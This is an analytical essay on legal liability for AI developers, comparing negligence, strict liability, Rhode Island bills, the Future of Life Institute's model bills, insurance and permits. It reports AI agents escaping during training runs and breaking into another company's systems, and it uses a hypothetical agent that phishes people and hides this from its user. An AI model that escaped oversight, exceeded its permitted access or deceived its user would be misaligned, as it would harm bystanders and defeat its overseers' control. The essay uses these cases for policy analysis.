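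Negligence law can do better than strict liability here, though not by as much as Ramakrishnan suggests. Suppose the developer knows that a jury would hold it liable unless it had adopted the advanced regime. Adopting that regime costs $50 million and removes the threat of damages. Stopping at the basic regime costs $60 million, made up of $10 million for the regime and $50 million in expected damages. The developer therefore chooses the advanced regime, which it would not do under strict liability.

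Ramakrishnan writes that negligence law also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on his own figures the incentive is far too small. A developer that took no precautions would face a two per cent chance of losing $5 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million, while the comprehensive regime costs $200 million. Even if juries would find it negligent for doing anything less, the developer would do best to stop at the basic regime and risk being held liable. A company with only $5 billion to lose has too little at stake for either negligence or strict liability to make the comprehensive regime worth its cost.

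The larger developer takes every safety step under strict liability, even though a $200 billion disaster would bankrupt it too. The advanced regime becomes worthwhile once a court could collect more than $8 billion, and the comprehensive regime once it could collect more than $37.5 billion. Under negligence law, a company with $100 billion would stop at the advanced regime if that were enough to satisfy a jury. In this example, strict liability therefore leads a rich company to take more precautions than negligence would, unless the jury demands the comprehensive regime. Ramakrishnan's objection applies most strongly to small developers, and to disasters so large that even the richest company could pay only a tiny part of the damage.

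Victims could recover only what a court could collect from the company, which may be much less than its valuation. An AI company's valuation is the price investors put on all its shares, and it depends largely on the profits they expect in the future. The company cannot hand those profits over, and investors may stop expecting them after a catastrophe. Shareholders normally don't have to pay a company's debts from their own money, so the victims would have to share the company's cash, any equipment it owned, and whatever a buyer would pay for the rest of the business. A high valuation could still make a company cautious, because bankruptcy would wipe out its shares, and shareholders might lose much more than the victims received.

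Ramakrishnan also expects strict liability to shift influence within a company from lawyers to businesspeople and programmers. Under negligence law, the chief lawyer can tell the other executives that following the best safety practices may save the company after a disaster, which would not be true under strict liability. The lawyer could still say that good practices make a disaster less likely, but the engineers presumably know that already.

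Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter harm too large for anyone to pay for. His main solution is to charge companies for near misses, and he would also require them to carry insurance. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion of expected harm. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, giving each another $20 million, so that the company also pays for the risk it took.

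That would be 200 times the compensation, and Weil accepts that courts resist such large multiples. They also normally require proof of malice or recklessness, so judges or legislators would have to change the law. The extra damages would depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If the jury put it at 0.02 per cent, they would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

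Weil would also allow punitive damages of this kind in negligence cases, so they would not depend on treating training as abnormally dangerous. His example concerns a system that a company had already put to use. The scheme also works only if smaller accidents tend to come before catastrophes, which he acknowledges may not happen, and only if those accidents injure someone who can sue. OpenAI's September 2026 incident caused no known loss, so a court would have had no award to add punitive damages to.

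## Rhode Island's bills of 2025 and 2026

Weil would rather have legislatures than courts make AI developers strictly liable, and he writes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that he helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 to do so. The House version is H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025). It would require a company that trained a very large model to pay when the model harmed a bystander by doing something that would be negligent or criminal if a person did it. The company would be liable because of the model's later conduct, not because it trained the model.

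### Which models and which developers

H 5224 covers a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer estimates the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning a covered model creates a new covered model if it takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. The bill also covers "derivatives", which include exact copies, copies with cheap fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software.

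The developer is whoever "performs the initial training" of a covered model, or does enough fine-tuning to create a new one. The developer stays responsible for derivatives that other people control. In the earlier example, Alder published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and Birch cheaply fine-tuned it. If Alder's run cost more than $100 million, Alder is a developer under the bill, while Birch has only made a derivative of Alder's model and is not a developer.

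Under the common law, courts usually refuse to hold makers strictly liable for dangerous things that have left their control. H 5224 would override that rule for models of this size. Plaintiffs would also no longer have to prove that training is uncommon or that it carries a highly significant risk.

### What the model has to do

The victim must be a "non-user", and the model's conduct must have proximately caused an injury that would count as harm in an ordinary negligence case. The conduct must also be something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. Neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model can have intended the conduct or been able to reasonably anticipate it. The bill does not cover defamation.

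This resembles an employer's liability for its staff more than liability for blasting. If a delivery driver carelessly hits someone, the company that employs him usually has to pay even if it hired and supervised him well. Rose (2026), a member of Rhode Islanders for Personal Privacy, compared AI systems with employees in testimony for the bill's later version.

Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails that trick them into revealing passwords. It hides what it is doing, so a careful user would not notice. Suppose the agent runs on Alder's model, and one of its emails also brings down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The patient was not using the model, a person who did the same would be committing a crime, and the user had no reason to expect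 it. Alder would therefore have to pay, however careful it was. Victims who lost only money would have a weaker claim, because negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

Now suppose that one of Birch's customers asks the model to shut down the same hospital, and the same patient is injured. The customer intended the conduct, so H 5224 gives the patient no claim against Alder. The patient could sue the customer, or try to prove that Birch or Alder was negligent.

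Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil*, told the House Judiciary Committee that the bill left out misuse because existing law probably already makes the user liable. That liability is of little use to victims if the user is an unidentified hacker abroad. He defended limiting the bill's protection to non-users by arguing that they had not chosen to take the risk. In his article he adds that users who suffer harm can at least take their business elsewhere.

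The words "reasonably anticipated" create a problem even when nobody misuses the model. A user might know that agents occasionally break into computers, think the chance is tiny, and sensibly go ahead. If the agent then breaks into a computer, the user has not been negligent, but a court could find that the user could have anticipated it. The victim might then have no good claim against either the user or the developer. Developers would be liable for less harm as reports of misbehaving agents spread, because users could anticipate more of it.

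The bill is also hard to apply to harm during a training run, when the developer is arguably the model's user. If the agent that OpenAI was training in September 2026 had damaged the outside chatbot's systems, OpenAI, as the user, could probably have anticipated the escape because its agents had escaped before. That would defeat the strict liability claim. A court could avoid this result by reading "user" to exclude the developer, but the bill doesn't define the word. The developer might also argue that a model isn't a covered model until its training has passed 10^26 operations.

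Some torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking. Fraud, for instance, requires an intention to deceive. H 5224 therefore requires the court to presume that the model had the same mental state as a person who behaved that way would have had. The developer can rebut this presumption with evidence, but can't argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

### The two defences

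H 5224 gives developers two defences, which they must prove. The first applies if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. If a model driving a van hits a cyclist whom a careful human driver could not have avoided, its developer owes nothing.

The second defence covers a "capabilities failure", in which the model performs worse than its user intended or expected but does nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it. For example, a model that checks scans for a hospital might miss a tumour too faint for a competent radiologist to see.

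Both defences largely repeat what the victim already has to prove. A victim who shows that a human would have been negligent to act as the model did has usually also shown that the model fell below the human standard. The first defence might still matter in professions with their own standards, such as radiology.

H 5224 would therefore make a developer liable even if it was careful, but only if its model's conduct was faulty. Strict liability for blasting has no such condition, so a blasting firm pays for its neighbours' cracked walls even if everyone on the site was careful. Weil argues that strict liability makes companies bear the full cost of the harm they cause others, but the bill he helped design would make them bear only part of it.

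This could change which model a developer trains. In the earlier example of three training runs, a developer liable for all the harm chose the middle one. If half the harm came from deliberate misuse and H 5224 covered only the other half, the developer would expect to keep $1.45 billion from the middle run ($1.6 billion minus $0.15 billion in damages) and $1.5 billion from the largest ($2 billion minus $0.5 billion). It would choose the largest, as it would if it paid no damages.

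### The gap for fine-tuned models

Suppose Birch spends $5 million on fine-tuning Alder's model with 5 × 10^24 operations. Its version is not a new covered model, because that would take at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives doesn't cover it either, because that clause applies only to fine-tuning that costs no more than $1 million. If Birch's version is neither a covered model nor a derivative, Alder is not strictly liable for what it does. Birch isn't liable under the bill either, because it has not done enough fine-tuning to be a developer.

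To get around this, a victim's lawyer could argue that Birch's version is still a covered model, because its training includes the 3 × 10^26 operations that Alder carried out. But the bill would then hardly need its separate rules for fine-tuning, and courts try to avoid readings that make parts of a statute pointless. A better argument is that Birch's version is a derivative, because derivatives include any copy "combined with other software" and nearly every model that reaches customers runs inside other software. A court might accept this, although it would make the limits on fine-tuning matter much less.

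The gap may come from how Rhode Island adapted a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of the definitions are nearly identical to those in AGORA's unofficial copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). But under California's bill, a model copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Rhode Island changed the cost condition to no more than $1 million. If it had kept the $10 million figure, Birch's version would have been a derivative.

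### The 2026 version

Representative Lauren Carson, who had sponsored H 5224, tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new bill kept H 5224's comparison with human conduct but changed most of the limits.

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus derivatives | AI systems of any size |
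| Who can claim | Non-users | Anyone injured, including users |
| The claim fails if a user or intermediary | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
| What the defences block | Strict liability under the bill | All liability, including under the common law and existing statutes |

The official explanation printed with H 8052 gives no reason for the changes, and neither does the notice of the bill's hearing in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *House Judiciary Committee meets twice this week to hear several bills* (2026).

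Without a threshold, the bill no longer applies only to frontier developers. It treats anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model as a developer, including a student who adapts a small model on a laptop. In *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052*, Wayland (2026) objected on behalf of the company PRA Group that the bill would probably cover parties its supporters did not have in mind.

The new wording on negligence is an improvement. A user who foresees a tiny risk and sensibly goes ahead is not negligent, so the victim could now recover from the developer.

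The absolute defences, however, could leave some victims worse off than they are today. Suppose a developer knows of a cheap repair that would help its driving model avoid pedestrians, but doesn't make it. The model still drives as well as a careful person, and it runs someone over. Under existing law, the victim could sue the developer for negligently failing to make the repair. Under H 8052, the developer could defeat that claim too by proving that the model had met the human standard.

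It is hard to know how often this would happen, because the defences apply only to a "covered model or covered model derivative" and H 8052 no longer defines either term. If a court took them to mean any AI system, every developer could use the defences. If it took them to mean very large models, as in 2025, the student with the laptop would be strictly liable and could not use the defences available to OpenAI. The definition of fine-tuning also refers to covered models, so it is unclear which fine-tuning makes someone a developer.

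### Objections and the sponsors' case

The main opponents were TechNet, a network of technology companies, and the Rhode Island Business Coalition. Gilrein (2025) objected on TechNet's behalf that H 5224 treated models of a certain size as inherently dangerous regardless of how they were used. He called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and expected it to become outdated quickly. The threshold may be badly placed, but the developer of a large model that never does anything wrongful would owe nothing under the bill.

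Gilrein also warned that developers would stop publishing the weights of large models because they could not account for later misuse. His warning overlooks the bill's exclusion of misuse that the user or an intermediary intended or could have anticipated, though a developer that published its weights would still be liable if someone else's modified copy misbehaved in a way nobody could have expected. His complaint that the bill never defined "user" is fairer, since he could not tell whether the word meant the business that deploys a model, its customers, or both.

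In a letter that TechNet also signed, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) argued that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be responsible for that step. The original developer often can't see how other companies use its model, and those companies are better placed to manage the risks. This argument is persuasive when the danger comes from where someone uses the model, such as a hospital ward. It is less persuasive when the model does something criminal during an ordinary task, because the developer shaped that behaviour in training and the business using the model may be unable to detect it.

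The Coalition cited a medical billing start-up by two Brown University students as an example of local innovation, but conceded that it fell below the bill's threshold. In the Coalition's later letter, Chenevert (2026) used the same example without that concession and still described the bill as limited to non-users, which was no longer true.

TechNet (2026) argued that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety, since a careful developer would have to pay anyway. But a developer that pays for harm saves money by preventing it, and under H 8052 it could avoid paying if its model met the human standard of care. TechNet also thought it would be very hard to trace an injury to a particular development decision, but the victim would only have to connect the injury to what the model did. Its objection to the first defence was stronger, since there may be no human standard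 of care for some of the things a general-purpose model can do.

TechNet used its strongest language against the presumed mental states, calling them an "unworkable legal fiction". Weil accepts that many people doubt AI systems have mental states. But the presumption depends on what a person who behaved the same way would have been thinking, so a court could apply it without deciding whether the model had a mind.

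Three weeks after the 2025 House hearing, the sponsors set out their reasons in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). The press release addresses the opponents' complaint about misuse without mentioning their letters. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the Senate version, said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI". According to the release, if the user has done nothing wrong, the victim is unlikely to recover damages from the user and will have trouble proving that the developer was negligent. Gu wanted to give developers a reason to build safe systems, and Carson wanted a minimum standard in place before AI spread further into finance and health care.

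None of the three bills became law. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), the House Judiciary Committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study on 11 February 2025, the day of its hearing. FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) records the same recommendation for the Senate version on 18 March, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists that bill as dead from 20 June. H 8052, which had no Senate companion, was also recommended for further study at its hearing on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Castro's *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI, crypto* (2026) listed it that July among the year's failed AI bills.

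## The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that any state legislature could adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis 2026) argues that whoever develops and releases the most powerful AI systems should be subject to the rule for other ultrahazardous activities if those systems cause a catastrophe. The bill expressly declares training abnormally dangerous, which the Rhode Island bills did not. But its liability clause does not mention training and would probably work without that declaration.

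### Whether training alone is enough

Section 5(a) of the bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, makes the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that Alder, the large company in the earlier example, has trained but not yet released. If "and" means that the activity requires all three steps, Alder has not carried out that activity. But "and" can also cover each item separately, just as a sign that bans eating, drinking and smoking applies to someone who only smokes. The bill's findings refer to "development and release", which slightly favours the narrower reading, that all the steps are required.

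If the stolen model causes a catastrophe, Alder may be strictly liable whether or not the model was released. Section 5(b) makes a frontier developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", with no mention of release. The bill limits this liability to developers in the model's "chain of development", which a company can join by designing, training, fine-tuning, modifying or releasing the model. Alder trained the model, so it is in the chain. Section 5(b) would also cover a model that escaped during a training run or a test, so it would not matter whether testing counts as training.

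Alder could reply that section 5(b) only states the consequence of carrying on the activity in section 5(a), and so has the same limits. Otherwise section 5(a) would seem to have no effect.

Section 5(a) has another effect, however, because it declares the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and the common law sets no minimum amount of harm. A family that lost one relative could cite the declaration and claim under the ordinary strict liability rule for blasting. The word "and" would then matter a great deal, because the family could not use section 5(b).

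The Institute evidently doesn't want this result. Its two-page summary of the bill describes frontier development as ultrahazardous "but only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". Section 5(a) contains no such qualification, and adding one would be odd, because blasting is abnormally dangerous whether or not anyone gets hurt. A legislature that wanted to limit strict liability to catastrophes could delete the declaration and keep section 5(b).

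### Which companies and which models

The bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The threshold is printed in square brackets so each state can choose its own.

Under the bill, a frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. The definition does not mention computing power, and it excludes any model that its developer designs and deploys for a single narrow task.

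The compute threshold therefore determines which developers are strictly liable, and a developer can be strictly liable for harm done by a model that its large run did not produce. Suppose Alder finishes its run of 3 × 10^26 operations and later trains a much smaller model, with 10^25 operations, that turns out to be good at designing viruses. If someone uses the small model to start an epidemic, Alder is strictly liable. If Cedar, a company that has never done a large run, had trained the same model, the victims of the epidemic would have to rely on existing law.

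The public faces the same danger from both companies, though there may be a case for treating them differently, since Alder can probably pay more and might have used its large model to teach the small one. The Institute's summary also describes the covered models as "trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs", which the bill doesn't require. A legislator who read only the summary would not realise that Alder could be strictly liable for its smaller models.

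### What counts as a catastrophe

Harm is catastrophic under the bill if it reaches any one of four levels:

- 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The bill adds up all the deaths that one developer's models cause over any twelve months, even if they happen separately, and it counts injuries the same way. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that she died as a result, according to The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). A hundred deaths caused this way in a year would count as a catastrophe under the bill. A company with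 500 million users would reach that total if its models caused the death of one user in every five million that year.

The families of the first 99 people killed would have no claim under section 5(b) until somebody else died, and they might never learn how many others had died. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 probably did not cause a catastrophe under this definition, because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on anything like this scale.

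Adding up the deaths also makes the definition of a frontier model circular. The model must be capable of causing a catastrophe, and after a hundred people have died, their families can cite the deaths as proof that it was. A mediocre chatbot that occasionally gives bad medical advice would qualify if enough people used it. The requirement of dangerous capability would then exclude almost nothing, since only people whose harm was part of a catastrophe can sue under section 5(b).

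A developer would also find it hard to know before training, or even before release, whether the bill applied to a model, so the bill might have little effect on what the developer chose to train. A court could reduce the circularity by asking what the model could do on its own, or what tests had shown before anyone died, but the bill does not require either.

In May 2026 Illinois legislators were debating a bill that used similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. Senate Bill 3444 would exempt developers that had published safety plans from liability for mass deaths or $1 billion of property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. Even a negligent developer could therefore avoid liability for harm large enough to make a careful one liable under the Institute's bill. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers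 debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

### A model trained in 2027 and misused in 2029

Suppose that in 2027 Alder trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. In 2028 Birch, a small company, removes the safeguards with cheap fine-tuning and sells access. In 2029 one of Birch's customers uses the model to poison a city's water supply. The attack kills 150 people, and the damages come to $2 billion.

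Alder is a frontier developer, and it is in the chain of development both because it trained the base model and because it released the weights. It would have to pay the whole $2 billion.

Birch would owe nothing under the bill, even though it removed the safeguards, because it has never carried out a large training run. The bill exempts businesses that deploy, resell or build on a model, cloud companies, suppliers of data and tools, ordinary users and accredited universities, provided that no frontier developer in the chain controls them. The families could still sue Birch for negligence. But Alder could not protect itself by requiring Birch to promise reimbursement as a condition of using the weights, because the bill voids such promises.

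Now suppose Birch is a large company that once did a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations for an unrelated model. Birch also counts as a frontier developer, and the families can collect the full amount from either company. If a court assigns 30 per cent of the responsibility to Alder and 70 per cent to Birch, Alder can pay the families and then claim $1.4 billion from Birch. If Birch has only $500 million left, Alder bears the remaining $1.5 billion.

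Alder's best defence is that the poisoner's crime broke the connection between Alder's conduct and the deaths. The bill has no clause on intervening acts, which is surprising because the Institute's own example of a catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. The bill removes a developer from the chain only if "no reasonable factfinder" could conclude that its contribution was a proximate cause, which would usually leave the matter to a jury. But the judges who dismissed the case against the fertiliser makers before trial might have dismissed this one too.

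A separate clause makes a developer that publishes its model's weights strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by modified versions. The attack in 2029 falls within that period, and developers know that people strip safeguards from published models. If the attack came in 2033, Alder would argue that the five-year limit overrides section 5(b), which has no time limit. If a court agreed, Alder would be better off than a company that had kept its model on its own servers. A time limit makes some sense for a company that can't recall what it has published, but it would also reward Alder for giving up control of its model.

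The statute's date could also matter. If the state adopted the bill in 2028, Alder would argue that it had already trained and released the model. Courts usually presume that a new statute does not impose liability for past conduct, and the bill has no clause on older models. Alder's argument is strong if the regulated conduct is training, but much weaker if it is causing a catastrophe. In either case, the new law could not have influenced Alder's decision to train the model.

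### The companion bill on defective products

The Institute published a second model bill in July 2026, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would have to prove that the model was defective, but the harm would not have to be catastrophic.

The definition of a frontier developer contains the same two conditions, joined by "or". Even as a small company, Birch would therefore count as a frontier developer, because it maintains a frontier model. The compute threshold has almost no effect on who qualifies under this bill, since anyone who develops a frontier model qualifies without it. The definition of a frontier model is also broader, since the model need only be capable of causing one death, or another serious harm, if it operated without meaningful human control.

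Yet the Future of Life Institute's summary of this second bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), describes the covered models as "trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs" and says that startups will not be liable, so Birch could reasonably feel misled.

| | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has done a run above 10^26 operations and has a frontier model | Meets either condition |
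| What victims must prove | The model caused a catastrophe | A defect in the model caused harm |
| Alder in the example | Strictly liable | Liable if the model was defective, unless Birch's changes were unforeseeable |
| Birch, as a small company | Exempt | Liable if the model was defective |

In deciding whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether people could monitor and stop it, how well the developer had tested it, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and how well the developer had protected the weights from theft. Much of this resembles asking whether the developer took reasonable care. Alder could avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that Birch's changes had caused the harm and were not reasonably foreseeable. Alder would probably fail, because the bill does not excuse a developer for changes that it should have known its release would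 enable.

The second bill helps the families in the example by making Birch liable, but it requires proof of a defect. It makes that proof easier by requiring developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If the records are missing, the court may assume that they would have counted against the developer. The bill also applies to models trained before it became law, if the harm comes afterwards. Neither of these rules depends on whether training is abnormally dangerous.

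### The Institute's reasons

The Institute thinks a single failure could cause more harm than any victim, business customer or insurer can absorb. Harm on that scale might also bankrupt the developer, so victims might not be paid in full.

Its argument about proof is better. Under the catastrophic harm bill, victims without access to the company's internal information would no longer have to show negligence or a defect. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so the bill would be stronger if it included the companion's record-keeping rule.

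The Institute also claims in its summary that people "can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care", and that frontier development is very risky even with safeguards. These are separate arguments. Negligence law already deals with companies that fail to take care, at least when victims can prove the failure. The Institute gives no evidence of how much risk remains when companies are careful.

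The Institute wants developers to make their models safe "before release". Liability for releasing a model would also give them a reason to do so. A model could be stolen or escape before release, which might justify liability for training as well, but the summary does not discuss this possibility.

### Declaring an activity dangerous by statute

The most obvious objection to the bill is that a legislature would be assuming that training a model is abnormally dangerous, when a plaintiff ought to have to prove it. No court is known to have found that it is. The bill's findings state that frontier AI carries a high risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate, but they cite no accident rates or test results.

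Some lawyers think a court might reach the same conclusion without a statute. Deven Desai, a business law professor at Georgia Tech, writes in The Conversation that AI programs "likely fit" the common-law standard. He sees an obstacle in the requirement that an activity not be in common usage, though less of one for a rogue model that most people cannot use. A statute would remove that obstacle and the dispute over whose care the words "by all actors" refer to. Porcaro also suggests that state legislatures could act, since tort law is mostly state law. However, the Institute's bill exempts the hosts and users he would hold liable, unless they are frontier developers themselves.

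Legislatures can impose strict liability where courts have refused to. The council of Washington, D.C. did so with the *Assault Weapon Manufacturing Strict Liability Act of 1990* (1990), which it passed in December 1990 and which took effect in March 1991. The act made manufacturers, importers and dealers of assault weapons liable when someone fired one in the District and injured or killed a person, even if the gun had no defect.

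A trial judge threw out a lawsuit under this law in 2002, ruling the law unconstitutional. In April 2005 the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest court, disagreed, according to Insurance Journal's *Firearm Manufacturers Target D.C. Strict Assault Weapon Liability Act* (2005). In the same decision, the court upheld the dismissal of the plaintiffs' negligence and nuisance claims, so their only remaining claim was the one the council had created. NRA-ILA (2008), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected that nearly all courts had rejected the principle behind the law. That was roughly true of the common law, which the council had changed by statute.

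The D.C. law supports section 5(b) better than section 5(a). The council specified who must pay and for which injuries, and did not have to declare that making guns was abnormally dangerous. Its law also covered only shootings inside the District, whereas the Institute's bill applies whenever people in the state could buy or use the model, even if the catastrophe happened elsewhere. If one state adopted the bill, a developer might face strict liability there for a disaster on another continent. That would invite the constitutional challenge that the D.C. law survived.

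But later in 2005 Congress passed a statute protecting the gun industry from many lawsuits over the misuse of its products. In 2008 the District's highest court, in an opinion by Judge Farrell, held that the statute required dismissal of the gun lawsuit.

Congress could do the same for AI, and the word "training" makes the Institute's bill easier to override. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two members of the House released a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The draft would preserve general laws and state authority over what happens once a developer deploys a model. Section 5(a) of the Institute's bill looks like a law about development. Section 5(b) would have a better chance of surviving, at least when a deployed model did the harm. *11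 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A broader objection is that liability would slow a valuable industry. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt". The Institute can answer that developers pay under section 5(b) only after a catastrophe, so those who are right about their models' safety will never have to pay. This is a good answer for a model that fails suddenly and kills a hundred people. It is less convincing for a popular chatbot whose rare mistakes together cause a hundred deaths while it helps many more people, because the developer would pay for the deaths but receive only part of the benefit.

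No legislature is known to have introduced the Institute's catastrophic harm bill by December 2026. The closest state proposal is New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October, which would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It comes from a different model bill, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, and it applies to providing a chatbot, not to training a model. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable for hacking by their agents, but only if the developers failed to use reasonable safeguards.

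## Insurance, licences and caps that apply before training begins

A damages rule makes a developer pay only after someone has been harmed. Suppose a state declares training abnormally dangerous just as Alder, the large company in the earlier examples, is ready to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Alder can still start the run. The declaration will affect its decision only if its managers think there is a real chance that the company will have to pay damages. If they are sure the model is safe, or expect any disaster to bankrupt the company anyway, they will probably go ahead as planned.

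Some proposals therefore make the developer do something first, such as buying insurance or getting a permit.

### Insurance as a condition of training

Weil would require companies to carry liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI systems. Only a legislature could impose this requirement. The minimum cover would rise with the model's dangerous abilities, which a company can measure before deployment but can only forecast before training. Weil was still proposing insurance that scales with capability in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's talk notice, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

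Alder could not start the training run unless an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. Weil wants the decision to involve someone more cautious than the developer, because the people running an AI company may underestimate the danger.

In the earlier example of three training runs, a developer that underestimated the harm from the largest run would choose it even under strict liability. An insurer that estimated the harm correctly would charge at least $1 billion to cover that run fully, leaving the developer with no more than $1 billion of its $2 billion profit. The middle run would leave about $1.3 billion after a premium of about $0.3 billion, so the developer would choose it despite its own mistaken estimate.

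Insurance could also help with Ramakrishnan's objection that damages can exceed a company's assets. In his example, a developer with $5 billion had too little to lose to spend another $150 million on the comprehensive safety regime, which cut the risk of a $200 billion disaster from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. If the law required $40 billion of cover and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the better regime would cut the premium from $200 million to $40 million. The developer would adopt it because the $160 million saving would exceed the extra $150 million cost.

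Both calculations assume that the insurer can judge the risk. Before a training run, an insurer would have to estimate the model's capabilities and find out whether agents will have internet access during training and how well the developer guards the weights. The developer has most of this information and a reason to make the run look safe. The insurer could send its own inspectors, or refuse to pay if the run exceeded an agreed number of operations, but it would still have to set the premium before the model existed.

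Insurers may also refuse a risk because they can't price it, so a new but harmless kind of run could be as hard to insure as a dangerous one. Weil accepts that no plausible policy could cover the largest catastrophes. A legislature that required full cover for such a loss would in effect ban the run, but requiring only the cover insurers were willing to sell would leave some victims unpaid.

A government can require insurance without imposing strict liability. Most American states make drivers carry insurance, although negligence law governs most road accidents. But a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so under negligence law the premium would not reflect any harm that a careful developer caused.

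The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group where Weil is a fellow, makes a similar point in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Even where insurance is compulsory, premiums stop reflecting the risk if a legislature exempts developers from liability or courts fail to enforce it. LawAI also concedes that some AI risks may be hard to model.

### The Center for AI Policy's permits

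In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model federal bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in its *Release* (2024) that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". The bill combined strict liability with a new federal agency that would decide which training runs could go ahead.

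According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the bill by the blogger thezvi, a model whose final training run used less than 10^24 operations would at first face no restrictions. A data centre performing 10^20 operations a second would pass that threshold in under three hours. To train a model above the threshold, a developer would have to register a plan in advance, including the maximum compute, the location and the model's purpose. The developer would then have to test the model every month and stop training if it scored 80 per cent on any of a set of benchmarks.

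Stricter rules would apply to a "high-concern" model, one at or near the frontier or with an ability that could pose a major security risk. Its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment. To get a training permit, Alder would have to describe the greatest abilities it intended the model to have and explain why they were safe. The agency would also consider Alder's plan for halting the run if the model did not develop as predicted, and its safeguards against the model escaping during training.

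These requirements are sensible, and an insurer would want to know most of the same things. But a permit review can only assess a developer's plan, and the plan may fail. OpenAI's September 2026 run, for example, did not stop automatically as the company had planned.

Three officials, chosen at random, would score each permit application within 60 days. They could require insurance as a condition of approval, and a good plan for obtaining it would improve the score. Thezvi supports permits for dangerous models but objects to the scoring because a company could spend heavily on a project without knowing what would get it approved. Officials could also favour companies they liked, because an applicant's reputation would count.

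Under these penalties, a developer that expected the agency to refuse it a permit might do better not to apply. The people responsible for training a model after a refusal could face 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving a frontier model without a permit carried a sentence of only six months to a year.

Besides requiring permits, the bill made developers strictly, jointly and severally liable and allowed punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model's misaligned behaviour was unforeseeable or that it had published the weights. But the bill made an exception for "bona fide error". If a court read this to cover any honest mistake, many victims would again have to prove something like negligence.

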